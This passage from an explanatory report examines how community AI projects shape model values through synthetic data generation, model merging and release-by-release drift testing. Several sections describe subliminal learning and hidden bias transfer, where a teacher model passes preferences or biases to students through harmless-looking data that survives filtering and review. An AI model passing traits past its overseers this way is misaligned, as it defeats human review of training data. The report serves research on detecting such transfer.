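To add knowledge, the teacher also receives a document on the subject. It writes questions and answers from the document, then checks that the answers are faithful to it. A project can therefore teach a model about subjects the teacher wasn't trained on. This also limits how much of the teacher's own slant enters the data, but a faithful answer will repeat any slant in the document. IBM's toolkit DiGiT includes a version of this method in which a model checks that each answer is faithful and relevant and that the document contains enough information to answer the question, but questions and answers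 from a one-sided document could pass all three checks.

### Training in phases

LAB then trains the model in three steps, with some earlier material mixed back into the later ones, which is called replay:

| Step | New material | Replayed material |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, part one | Knowledge with short answers | None |
| Knowledge, part two | Knowledge with long answers, and foundational skills | Part one |
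| Skills | Compositional skills | Both knowledge parts |

Replay helps a model keep a norm from an early step, whether or not the norm is mistaken. Sudalairaj and colleagues also saved several versions of the model during training and carried the best one forward. They compared the versions by their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, in the knowledge steps and on MT-Bench, the test of open-ended answers, in the skills step. Giving wiser advice about dying parents would not have helped a version get chosen unless it also scored well on these tests.

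### What the LAB paper tested

Sudalairaj and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the teacher and generated 1.2 million examples, of which 617,000 were for knowledge and 588,000 for skills. They trained two models on them, Labradorite-13B and Merlinite-7B, and compared each with other models that had the same base:

| Model | Base | MT-Bench | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
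| Labradorite-13B (LAB) | Llama-2-13B | 7.23 | 58.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-2-13B | 6.65 | 54.6 | 34.8 |
| Orca-2 | Llama-2-13B | 6.15 | 60.4 | 48.2 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama-2-13B | 7.20 | 54.8 | 43.8 |
| Merlinite-7B (LAB) | Mistral-7B | 7.66 | 64.9 | 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 6.84 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral-7B | 7.34 | 61.1 | 34.0 |

These were good results for early 2024, particularly Merlinite's. Orca-2, WizardLM and Zephyr had all learned from GPT-4, a stronger and much more expensive teacher than Mixtral. Labradorite's results were more mixed. It barely beat WizardLM on MT-Bench and did worse than both WizardLM and Orca-2 in mathematics.

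The other three tests covered science questions, everyday reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to. None of the six measured safety, social bias or moral advice. The design included instructions to be safe and respectful, but the researchers did not report whether these instructions made the models safer or more respectful.

They also chose Mixtral because its weights were open, it was cheap to run, and companies such as OpenAI typically forbid customers from using their models to improve other models. These practical reasons were sensible but unrelated to whether Mixtral's norms suited the community.

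### Inclusive computing terms

The public contribution on inclusive computing terms has six seed examples, each with a passage, a request to rewrite it and an answer. Two of them use the same sentence about copying databases, but one answer changes "master" and "slave" to "primary" and "secondary", while the other changes them to "parent" and "child". The seeds and the teacher's instructions suggest what would happen to this skill at each stage, though no actual run is reported here.

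Because the seeds include passages, the teacher would follow a longer procedure. The blog post *Synthetic Data Generation with InstructLab* prints the instructions for this procedure, which first tell the teacher to write new passages for the task. They also forbid offensive content, but a useful passage for this skill has to contain a term that somebody finds offensive. A very cautious teacher might write passages with nothing to replace, then change a harmless word because the task seems to require a change.

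Next, the teacher would write requests to revise each passage and mark each request 1 or 0. A polite request for more inclusive wording would easily get a 1. The criteria cover length, language, relevance, harm and whether the passage contains what is needed for an answer, but not whether the passage needs revising.

The teacher has to match the style of an example when it answers. Three of the six seed examples deal with "master" and "slave". Two of them use "primary" and "secondary" instead, and one uses "parent" and "child". If the teacher were given each of the three equally often and always copied its wording, a third of the new answers would say "parent" and "child". If it tended to use "primary" and "secondary" whatever the example, the answers would be more consistent, but the choice of terms would come from Mixtral rather than the contributors.

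The final grading would not remove this inconsistency, because the grader scores one answer at a time and both replacements are correct. The grader would probably reject an answer that left "slave" in the sentence, insulted the reader, or made the wrong database the authoritative copy. It would be less likely to reject one that replaced "master" in "master's degree", especially since the teacher would have made that change itself.

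The grading scale could also favor answers that explain more than the user asked for. All six seed answers are plain rewrites without any explanation, which fits the scale's description of a 2. An answer that added a paragraph on the history of the word "master" might get a 3. Sudalairaj and colleagues say the last stage removes answers that are incorrect, irrelevant or against the instructions, which suggests that it keeps answers graded 2. But a project that kept only answers with the top grade could teach its model to lecture people who only asked for a rewritten sentence.

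The inconsistency matters very little for this skill, since a reader will understand either pair of terms. If the subject were a dying parent, the same procedure could preserve two incompatible answers, and the grader could give both a 3.

### The case for letting a model rewrite contributions

The strongest reason to expect generation to improve a community's data is that it evens out differences in quality. One seed answer about databases misspells "synchronized", and the teacher would almost certainly spell it correctly in new examples. The teacher can also expand short answers, remove insults and apply the same instructions to every leaf, which no group of volunteers could do by hand for a million examples.

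This could also stop some malicious contributions. If the seller of fake cures submitted seeds that recommended a product, the teacher's instructions would still require factual accuracy. A teacher that could identify the cure as fake might leave it out or give the answer a 1. In a shared dataset such as OpenAssistant's, an advertisement that the volunteers missed would have reached the model unchanged.

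But the instructions also require the teacher to match the example's style and format. If the seller had written sensible advice with a slight bias towards expensive treatments, the teacher would have been unlikely to correct the bias and could have reproduced it in hundreds of new examples. Generation is therefore best at removing errors that the teacher can detect without being told what the community wants.

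### The same model as author and judge

In LAB, the teacher model also grades its own answers. If it treats hiding a diagnosis as kind, it may write answers that do so and grade them highly. A second model could catch some of these answers, but only if its norms were different. *SDG Hub* (Saluja, Bhandwaldar and Sudalairaj, 2025) describes a newer toolkit that builds data generation from separate blocks. This should make it easier to use different models for writing and grading, but somebody would still have to decide which was right when they disagreed.

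Grading can also change a model's norms without passing any bad answers. Suppose the teacher writes 100 answers to questions about morphine, half of them frank and half guarded. It rejects 40 per cent of the frank answers and 10 per cent of the guarded ones, which leaves 30 frank and 45 guarded. A reviewer could find each of the 75 acceptable, but the share of frank answers has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent.

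*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the same possibility. The researchers trained student models on the records of biased teacher models after filtering out visible signs of the bias. In 8 of 10 sets of experiments, students tended to pick up more of the bias when the filter removed more of the data. That could be chance, and larger models inherited the bias even when the filter kept nearly everything. But the researchers warn that a reviewer could approve every remaining example and still miss a pattern in the collection as a whole.

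### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a preference to a student model through unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student then became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. In research on emergent misalignment, models had learned from bad answers, but these lists contained nothing a reviewer would object to.

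Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. One plausible explanation is that training on a teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If the two started from the same weights, the student can then also pick up teacher behaviour that is not mentioned in the text.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the effect in open models. In one experiment, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love wolves and had it produce number sequences. They removed every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned another copy of Qwen on them. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. These are the shares of its answers that contained the word "wolf":

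| Student | Share of answers with "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 50.4% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.0% |

An adapter's rank is the number of columns in its matrix B, so it determines how much the adapter can learn. The effect was strongest at moderate ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's weights instead of an adapter.

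The effect also depended on the system prompt. The students in the table were trained and tested with the same prompt, which introduced the model as Qwen. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the rank-32 student's share fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. When the prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, a rank-8 student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers.

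Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their results support this for the open models they tested, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. The count is also slightly too high, because it includes answers such as "wolverine".

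This effect probably posed little risk to InstructLab's main models, because their teacher, Mixtral, was a different model from the ones they were built on: Llama, Granite and Mistral-7B. Mistral AI made both Mixtral and Mistral-7B, but Llama and Granite came from other companies. The opinions in Mixtral's answers could influence the students much more directly.

Contributors who tried InstructLab at home came closer to the experimental conditions. InstructLab trained models on laptops with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, and warned that this only roughly approximated the full process. *InstructLab and Taxonomy tree* (2024) describes one such attempt. Its author plays the drums as "TNM – Drummer", but Merlinite had confused them with a different drummer. To correct this, the author had Merlinite write training data and then fine-tuned Merlinite on it.

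When a model generates training data for a copy of itself, the teacher and student share most of their preferences. The main difference would be the instructions the teacher receives while writing the data. InstructLab's instructions described the teacher as a cautious assistant, much as the researchers' instructions described their teacher as loving wolves. Some of that caution might pass into an adapter even through examples about an unrelated subject such as drumming, though nobody seems to have tested this. The risk would be greater if the contributor used a teacher that someone else had fine-tuned from the same base model to hold strong political views.

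### Bias in ordinary-looking data

Community projects rarely train on lists of numbers, so studies of ordinary text are more relevant to them. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B on harmless-looking datasets written by a deliberately biased teacher model. All three became more biased on BBQ, a test that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. Creative writing datasets caused the largest increases, but even code datasets raised the bias measure by 7.9 points on average.

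The researchers conclude that the effect does not depend on a particular type of model. This is weaker evidence against the shared-base condition than it seems, because they describe the Mistral and OLMo results as coming from an "own-data setting", so it is unclear whether a teacher from one family biased students from another. They also report the largest increase measured at any point in training, so a project that stopped at a different point might see a smaller increase.

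*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that both the generating model and its prompts affected which traits the student acquired. This matters for a taxonomy because its maintainers choose the model and write most of the prompt, while contributors supply only the seeds. Removing openly biased examples may also not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits spread in clusters, so a student can acquire a trait related to its teacher's. Maintainers who test only for the trait they suspect could miss the related one.

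Researchers have made some progress in detecting hidden bias. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) turned each answer in a dataset into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean answer, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which teacher model had written the data, and 0.46 when they did not.

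This favours open projects, which can publish the name of their teacher model. But the method needs clean answers for comparison. The maintainers could probably agree on clean answers about fake cures, but they would have to settle whether to tell a patient the truth before they could measure anyone's bias on that question. Even if they knew a bias's topic, they would still not know which examples to delete.

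### Generating data from written rules

LAB's teacher learns what a community wants mostly from a few examples. A project could instead write down its norms and generate examples from them. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this with rules taken from OpenAI's published specification for model behavior.

SpecAlign labels each rule by subject, by whether it encourages or forbids something, and by the stage of a conversation it applies to. It then selects 8 to 13 varied rules and ranks them by priority. One model plans a difficult request and another writes it, with up to five attempts to make a third model break a rule. When a judge model finds a violation, the system keeps the bad answer, then shows the rules to the model in training and prompts it for a better one. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the better answer.

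Wang and colleagues tested ten sets of rules on three models, with 277 to 720 pairs of answers for each set. Compliance with the rules improved in all 30 cases. On average, it rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also became better at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous, so they had not improved by refusing more. Each pair cost about four cents to produce, so even 720 pairs cost under $30.

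This is promising for a community that can agree on rules. Maintainers could write a rule that the model should use "primary" and "secondary", and the system would look for requests where the model broke it.

However, the order of priority can let the wording of rules decide whose values prevail. Among rules for the same stage, an absolute prohibition outranks a milder one, and any prohibition outranks an encouragement. If the nurse wrote "Never help a family hide a diagnosis" and the doctor wrote "Help families protect frail patients", the nurse's rule would take priority. If the nurse instead wrote "Encourage families to be honest" and the doctor wrote "Never reveal what a family wants to withhold", the doctor's rule would take priority, even though neither person's views had changed. A community using this system would need to set its own priorities for conflicts it cared about.

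Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system will spread any bias in the rules and that it gives more control to whoever writes them. They relied heavily on language models to build and judge the tests, and did not study how the trained models behaved over long periods of use. Their results show that a project can get a model to follow written rules more closely, at least on tests like these, but not that volunteers with conflicting norms could write the rules together.

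### An experiment on a real taxonomy

Researchers could test whether synthetic data generation filters or spreads contributors' values by planting known norms in a taxonomy and tracing them through to the finished model. InstructLab's archived taxonomy has only 16 leaves, so they would need to add many ordinary skills to make the test realistic. They would then prepare four versions of the taxonomy: one with the nurse's seeds about diagnoses, one with the doctor's, one with both, and one with neither.

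Each version would go to two teachers that already give different advice about diagnoses, one that shares the student's base model and one that does not. The researchers would run each pairing once with LAB's general instructions and once with a written rule that the model should first find out what the patient wants, making 16 combinations. Nief and colleagues found that results varied more when they regenerated the data than when they repeated the training, so each combination would need at least three new datasets, or 48 training runs in all. The researchers should train all the weights and repeat a few runs with LoRA.

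People from both communities would record which norm appeared in the examples before and after grading, and in the trained model's answers to reworded questions. Each teacher model could also grade the other's examples, which would show how much the results depend on having the same model write and grade them. This comparison would need no additional training.

Generation would be spreading contributors' values if the models followed the nurse or the doctor depending on whose seeds they had received. It would be replacing those values with the teacher's if the models followed their teacher regardless of the seeds. It would be a filter only if the models with the written rule followed that rule whichever seeds and teacher they had.

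The version with neither contributor's seeds would help identify hidden influence. If its students, trained only on examples about synonyms, birds and spreadsheets, still adopted their teacher's advice about diagnoses, reviewing the leaves on sensitive subjects would not be enough to control a model's values.

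## Whether merging preserves safe behaviour

A project can review every example in its own dataset and still lose safe behaviour when it merges its model with someone else's. Suppose a hospice's model refuses to help a user poison a relative, and a stranger's model with the same base is better at calculating doses. The stranger may have trained only on arithmetic and not noticed that this weakened the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning chat models on harmless datasets can have this effect. The hospice wants the stranger's arithmetic and its own model's refusals, but it can't simply choose which behaviours the merged model takes from each.

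In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that these passed on a model's misalignment along with its expertise. In this research, safety mostly means refusing requests that nearly everyone considers harmful, which is much narrower than a community's values.

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy applies to merging methods that decide how much each model counts by testing settings on a set of examples. If all the examples are arithmetic problems, such a method can choose a setting that weakens refusals, because the test doesn't measure them. They therefore used synthetic examples of both safe conduct and the wanted skills to choose the settings. Suppose one setting gives an error of 0.30 on arithmetic and 0.50 on harmful requests, and another gives 0.35 and 0.20. A method that tests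 only arithmetic picks the first setting, while one that adds the two errors picks the second, because its total is 0.55 rather than 0.80.

This approach to merging treats safety as one more skill to optimise, so someone has to supply examples of safe behaviour. Such examples are easy to write for questions about poisoning but much harder to write for questions about terminal diagnoses.

### Adding alignment to a medical model

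A simpler method needs no safety examples. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) starts from a base model and two models derived from it, an expert in some field and a general chat model with safety training. The researchers call the task vectors of these two models the domain vector and the alignment vector. Their method, MergeAlign, adds both to the base:

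merged model = base model + domain vector + alignment vector

One study added an alignment vector, taken from Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B. The researchers then gave the merged models 3,021 requests from one safety dataset and 659 from another, and used other language models to judge whether the answers were safe. The merged models were as safe as the chat model and lost little of their medical or financial skill. Slerp, which blends two models' full weights along a curve, did about 10 per cent worse on safety.

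The researchers also tried to make the expert models safer through preference training with LoRA adapters. The medical model became about 15 per cent safer, the financial model didn't improve, and domain skill suffered. This comparison favours merging, because it sets a small adapter against all the safety training that Meta had put into its chat model. But it is realistic for a volunteer project, which can download Meta's model but could not afford to repeat that training. The project would also inherit Meta's standards for safe behaviour, including how candid the model is with people who are dying.

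In the Qwen-2.5 family, the method made a coding model safer with little loss in performance, but it made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is very sensitive to changes in the weights.

They also point out that their Llama chat model scored almost perfectly on their alignment tests, that all their models had seven or eight billion weights, and that they had not yet tested safety within each field. The last limitation would matter most to a hospice, because a medical model could refuse every request for a weapon and still give a family dangerous advice about morphine.

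### Merging models or mixing their data

If contributors are willing to share their data, a community can train one model on all of it instead of merging separate models. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025, with the goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by the goal or pair of goals each served. They then either trained one model per group and merged the five, or trained a single model on data selected from all ten datasets. They tested 13 ways of merging, including their own method, RESM, and three ways of selecting the data, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

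On Llama, the merging method RESM improved the three goals by an average of 15.0 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent for the best mixture. On Mistral, the figures were 3.4 and 1.5 per cent. But only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture on each model, and TIES gained just 0.5 per cent on Llama.

The Llama result is also less about safety than it looks. Yang and colleagues measured harmlessness by averaging two tests. SALAD-Bench measures how safely a model handles dangerous requests, and OR-Bench measures how often it answers harmless requests that merely look dangerous. Higher scores are better on both:

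| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain on the three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 91.2 | 27.0 | |
| Best mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| TIES merge | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| RESM merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

More than three-quarters of RESM's gain came from harmlessness, and all of that came from fewer needless refusals. The merged model handled dangerous requests slightly less safely than the original, while the mixture handled them slightly more safely. Fewer needless refusals help a nurse who wants the model to explain painkillers, but a reader would expect a gain in harmlessness to mean safer handling of dangerous requests.

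Merging did better on Mistral, whose original SALAD-Bench score was only 78.1. RESM raised the score to 84.3 and the best mixture raised it to 81.9, although RESM's honesty score fell a little. Merging seems to help more when a model's safety training is weak.

Aakanksha and colleagues, who also ran the study of local and global harms, made a similar comparison in 2024 across six languages. Merging improved safety by up to 10 per cent and general performance by up to 8 per cent compared with mixing. Combining models that were each fine-tuned on one language improved safety by about 7 per cent. That result is encouraging for a project like Aya, whose language groups could train their own models separately. Here too, some merging algorithms did not consistently improve safety and general performance.

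### Keeping safety and skill in separate weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, looked for the reason that safety gets lost. They blamed merging methods that judge a weight's importance by the size of its change, and tasks that pull the same weights in different directions. Their method, LED-Merging, has three steps:

1. Give each fine-tuned model examples of its task and score every weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as the weight changes. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, a rough estimate of how much the error would change without it. Score the base model's weights on the same examples.
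2. For each task, select the weights that score highly in both the fine-tuned model and the base.
3. If several tasks have selected the same weight, leave it out, so that no weight carries changes from two tasks. Add the remaining selected changes to the base model.

They tested the method on merges of chat, mathematics and coding models from three families. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with, so lower is better. These are the results, in per cent, for a Mistral-7B chat model and a mathematics model:

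| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8 | 53.1 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics model | 46.0 | 69.6 | 75.4 |
| Merged by adding task vectors | 55.8 | 69.6 | 60.9 |
| Merged with TIES | 62.0 | 79.8 | 59.2 |
| LED-Merging without step 3 | 63.0 | 85.3 | 72.9 |
| LED-Merging | 16.0 | 24.2 | 50.3 |

The TIES merge complied with harmful requests more often than either of its parents on both tests. Merging two Llama-2-13B models by adding task vectors had a similar result. The chat model complied with 28.3 per cent of HarmBench requests and the coding model with 15.5 per cent, but the merged model complied with 37.0 per cent. This is worse than one unsafe model making the merge unsafe, because a project could have checked both models, accepted both, and still released something less safe than either.

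LED-Merging did much better on safety, but on Mistral it lost the whole gain in school mathematics. The merged model scored 50.3, compared with 50.2 for the chat model before merging. On Llama-3-8B, the chat and mathematics models scored 81.1 and 79.0 separately but 49.9 when merged, so a user would have been better off with either original model. Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that the method preserves 95 per cent of utility, giving a GSM8K score of 52.4 as an example, but in the body they put the same score at 66.3 per cent of the specialist's.

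The results for coding support the method more strongly. The Llama-3-8B merge of chat and coding models complied with 14.8 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 21.5 per cent for the chat model and 61.3 per cent for the coding model. It also solved 47.2 per cent of the problems on one programming test, while the coding model solved 33.6 per cent.

Some of the other merges were so damaged that they could no longer follow instructions. Ma and colleagues left out these models' safety scores, because a model too broken to give useful answers won't give harmful ones either. A community that ranked merges by refusals alone could therefore put a broken model at the top.

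### Moving a chat model back towards its base

Merging can weaken a model's safety even when no outsider contributes a model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged chat models with their own base models to reduce the overconfidence that chat training tends to cause. A merge halfway between the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B halved the chat version's gap between confidence and accuracy on a hard multiple-choice exam, and raised accuracy from 39.8 to 44.1 per cent.

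They also measured how the merges affected safety, using ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset on which a higher score is safer, and WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which a lower score is safer:

| Gemma-3-12B | Following instructions | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Halfway | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 90 per cent chat model | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Chat model | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

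When merged a tenth of the way towards the base, the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage on ToxiGen but almost none of its ability to follow instructions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same step lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3. A maintainer who tested such a merge on everyday requests would probably notice nothing wrong.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging a chat model with its base model creates little danger because the base model is a "safety floor". In their view, any merge of the two must be at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download, so merging adds no new risk.

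The paper's own results don't support the claim that the merged models are at least as safe as the base. All nine Qwen merges scored worse than the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges did so on WMDP, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Differences this small could be noise, but the method was supposed to guarantee by construction that merging wouldn't reduce safety. Mixing two models' weights in some proportion doesn't mix their behaviour in the same proportion, as the Mistral merges also showed.

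A mild blend of two public models adds little risk. It might help a malicious person more than the base model does, since the base follows so few instructions. But that person can already download the chat model and remove its safeguards, or find a copy with the safeguards already removed.

However, most people who use a merged chat model expect it to behave like the original chat model, only better calibrated. If it gives a lonely user a hateful answer, it is no comfort that the base model would have been worse. The floor set by the base model limits how much danger a merge adds to the world, but it doesn't show how far the merged model falls short of what its users were led to expect.

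The two tests also don't measure refusals. WMDP measures what a model knows, and the Gemma chat model knew about as much as its base. A chat model is safer mainly because of what it declines to do with that knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that merging may weaken refusals, and strongly advise anyone using the technique to run thorough safety tests first.

Merging can also help a model keep its safe behaviour. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) studies safety-trained models that became less safe when developers fine-tuned them for a task. Merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduced this loss of safety and improved task performance, with no extra safety data. It helped because it moved the weights back towards the earlier, safer model. *SafeMERGE* merges in layers from a safety-aligned model only where the fine-tuned model's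 layers depart from safe behaviour. Contributors who fine-tune a chat model at home could use either method before they upload it, if they have kept the original.

### How to test a merged model

By March 2026, researchers had established that models merge best when they share a base, but it was less clear whether merging preserves safe behaviour. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did, and that users may find it easier to trick into misbehaving. They also report that the field has no standard procedure for evaluating merges and still needs methods that guarantee a limit on how much alignment a merge can lose.

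Projects also cannot approve a model once as safe for every merge. Song and Zheng describe research in which a model's compatibility depended on the merging method and the other models in the merge. In another study they cite, some combinations of models failed badly whatever the method. These failures correlated with differences in how the models represented their tasks internally, but hardly at all with the number of weights with opposite signs, the problem that TIES addresses.

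A common measure of a merge's success is retention, the merged model's score on a task divided by the score of the parent that specialised in it. Developers often average retention across tasks, which can hide a loss of safety. If a merge keeps all of its parents' mathematics and coding performance but only 30 per cent of their refusals, the average is 77 per cent. The geometric mean, which Song and Zheng describe as penalising a severe loss on any one task, is 67 per cent. Neither figure looks alarming, so a project should report refusals separately.

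Even "refusals" may be too broad a category. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to classify how harmful medical requests were, and another to refuse requests designed to get around its safeguards. They merged the two in four ways and describe the outcome as refusal overwriting recognition of harm, so the two skills interfered with each other even though both concerned safety.

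To find out which models interfere, a project can merge them in pairs and check whether each model keeps its skill. With 20 contributors, this means 190 merges, each of which takes little compute to make but still needs testing. Testing pairs could also miss problems that appear only when three models are merged. In the earlier TIES example, the largest change from safety training survived when one fiction writer joined the merge but was lost when a second joined.

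Song and Zheng recommend testing abilities in combination, because merges that pass separate tests may fail when a request needs several abilities at once. The hospice should therefore test the merged model on sums, on harmful requests, and on requests that combine the two, such as calculating a dose for someone who has hinted that they want to kill a relative.

### From laboratory merges to community merges

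In nearly all these experiments, the researchers merged two to five models. They knew the base model and how each parent had been trained, and they tested each parent before merging. They usually also knew which parent was safe. Ma and colleagues tried many settings for each method and kept the best.

A hobbyist merging models from Hugging Face may not know any of this, and someone may have removed the safeguards from an earlier model that one of the merged models was built from. Yang and colleagues merged 3, 6, 9 and 12 models and found that noise from the preference data built up as they added more. Song and Zheng report that a hostile contributor's weights can also affect how a merged model behaves.

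The successes do not generalise well, because MergeAlign needs a very well-aligned parent model, and LED-Merging needs models with a common base and good examples of each task. A project could meet these conditions by accepting only models fine-tuned from its own chat model, with records of their training, but someone merging whatever models score well on a leaderboard could not.

The failures seen in the laboratory apply to community projects much better than the successes do. Researchers sometimes merged models they had tested and got one that was less safe than any of them, and ordinary capability tests did little to reveal the problem. People who know less about their models have no reason to expect better results. A community needs to test the merged model itself, however much it knows about the original models, and test it again whenever the merge changes.

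None of the experiments shows whether merging preserves a norm on which decent people disagree. Refusing to help a poisoner may well be easier to preserve, because many parent models will have learned it in similar ways. The nurse's and the doctor's models learned opposite advice. No one has measured which advice a merged model would give, or whether it would give the same advice when a family rewords the question.

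### What would settle it

The most useful missing evidence is a survey of real community merges. Researchers could draw 300 at random from those with a published recipe and parent models that are still available. They would send the same harmful requests to each merge and its parents, and count the merges that complied more often than any of their parents. If none did, the true rate among such merges would probably be below 1 per cent. The researchers would also need a sample of merges without recipes, since people who document their work may be more careful.

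Researchers could then run a controlled experiment to find the cause. Twenty contributors would each fine-tune a copy of the same chat model on their own material, and the researchers would replace none, one, two or five of the fine-tuned models with models whose refusals they had weakened. They would merge each set by averaging, with TIES and with LED-Merging, and choose the merge settings once with safety examples and once without. They would also train one model on everyone's combined data. The test requests would have to differ from the safety examples, because otherwise a good result might only show that the merge had fitted those examples.

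The tests for every version should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, combined requests like the one about the dose, and several wordings of the siblings' questions about their parent. People would need to read a sample of the answers to catch models that seem safe only because their answers no longer make sense.

If the parents' own scores predicted how a merge behaved, a community could screen contributions as they arrived and do less testing afterwards. Otherwise, it would have to treat every merge as a new model. If the model trained on pooled data stayed safer than the merges, contributors who can share their data would have a good reason to do so, and merging would mainly be for people like the nurse, whose best examples are private.

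## Whether values drift as contributions accumulate

A community model changes with every release, and each change may be too small to worry anyone. A project can tell whether its model's norms have drifted only if it measured them early on and kept the results.

### Asking every release the same questions

The usual way to measure drift would be to write a fixed set of questions that call for a judgement, put them to every release in several wordings and languages, and keep the answers. Suppose one question is whether to tell a dying parent the diagnosis. Testers write it in ten ways, translate each version into five languages and ask each one five times, which gives 250 answers per release. They then sort the answers by the advice given. The results might look like this:

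| Advice | First release | Eighth release | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the parent | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| First find out what the parent wants | 50% | 35% | −15 |
| Keep it from the parent | 10% | 5% | −5 |

A change of 20 points could still be an accident of training. To check, the team could train the eighth release again on the same data. If the share of candid answers was 45 per cent the second time, most of the apparent drift would be noise. The change also wouldn't be drift if the maintainers had voted for more candour, so a project needs a record of its decisions to compare with the measurements.

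An average can hide drift as well. If candid answers rose from 40 to 70 per cent in English and fell from 40 to 10 per cent in Japanese, the average across the five languages wouldn't change. Testers should report each language separately. Testers who use a language model to sort the answers should also regrade the old answers whenever they replace that model, because a difference in how the two models grade could otherwise look like drift.

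### How consistent models' answers are

This method works only if a model's answers are reasonably stable to begin with. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. It compared a model's answers across paraphrases of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Its measure of inconsistency is zero when the probability a model gives each option stays the same, and about 0.46 when the model switches completely between two options.

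The larger models, with at least 34 billion weights, were about as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions, or more so. On related questions about American topics, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3. But that model's inconsistency varied by topic, from zero on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. A project that published only an average could report good consistency even if its model gave inconsistent answers on a topic like euthanasia.

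Moore and colleagues also found that base models were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them. But a model that always gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 50 per cent each would get a perfect score on their measure, so the base models may have scored higher because they were less decisive, rather than because fine-tuning damages coherence. The researchers couldn't investigate the cause because the chat models' makers had not published their fine-tuning data. OpenAssistant and Aya did publish theirs, so someone could check whether models trained on it are least consistent where the contributors contradict one another.

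The models in that study are now old, but newer models' answers also depend on wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the official and reworded versions of a 62-statement political questionnaire. Across all the models, the correlation between answers to the two versions was 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French, where 1 is a perfect match. For individual models and languages, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

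These correlations are high, but they show mainly that a model agreed most strongly with the same statements in both versions. If the new wording had moved every answer half a point to the right, the correlation would still be 1. Testers who add a new wording should therefore keep the old ones too, so they don't mistake a change in the questions for a change in the model.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4o's errors in reflecting a society's values were more than five times as high in languages with little digital text as in well-resourced ones. A project like Aya might therefore need many more questions in those languages to distinguish drift from ordinary error.

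### The limits of multiple-choice tests

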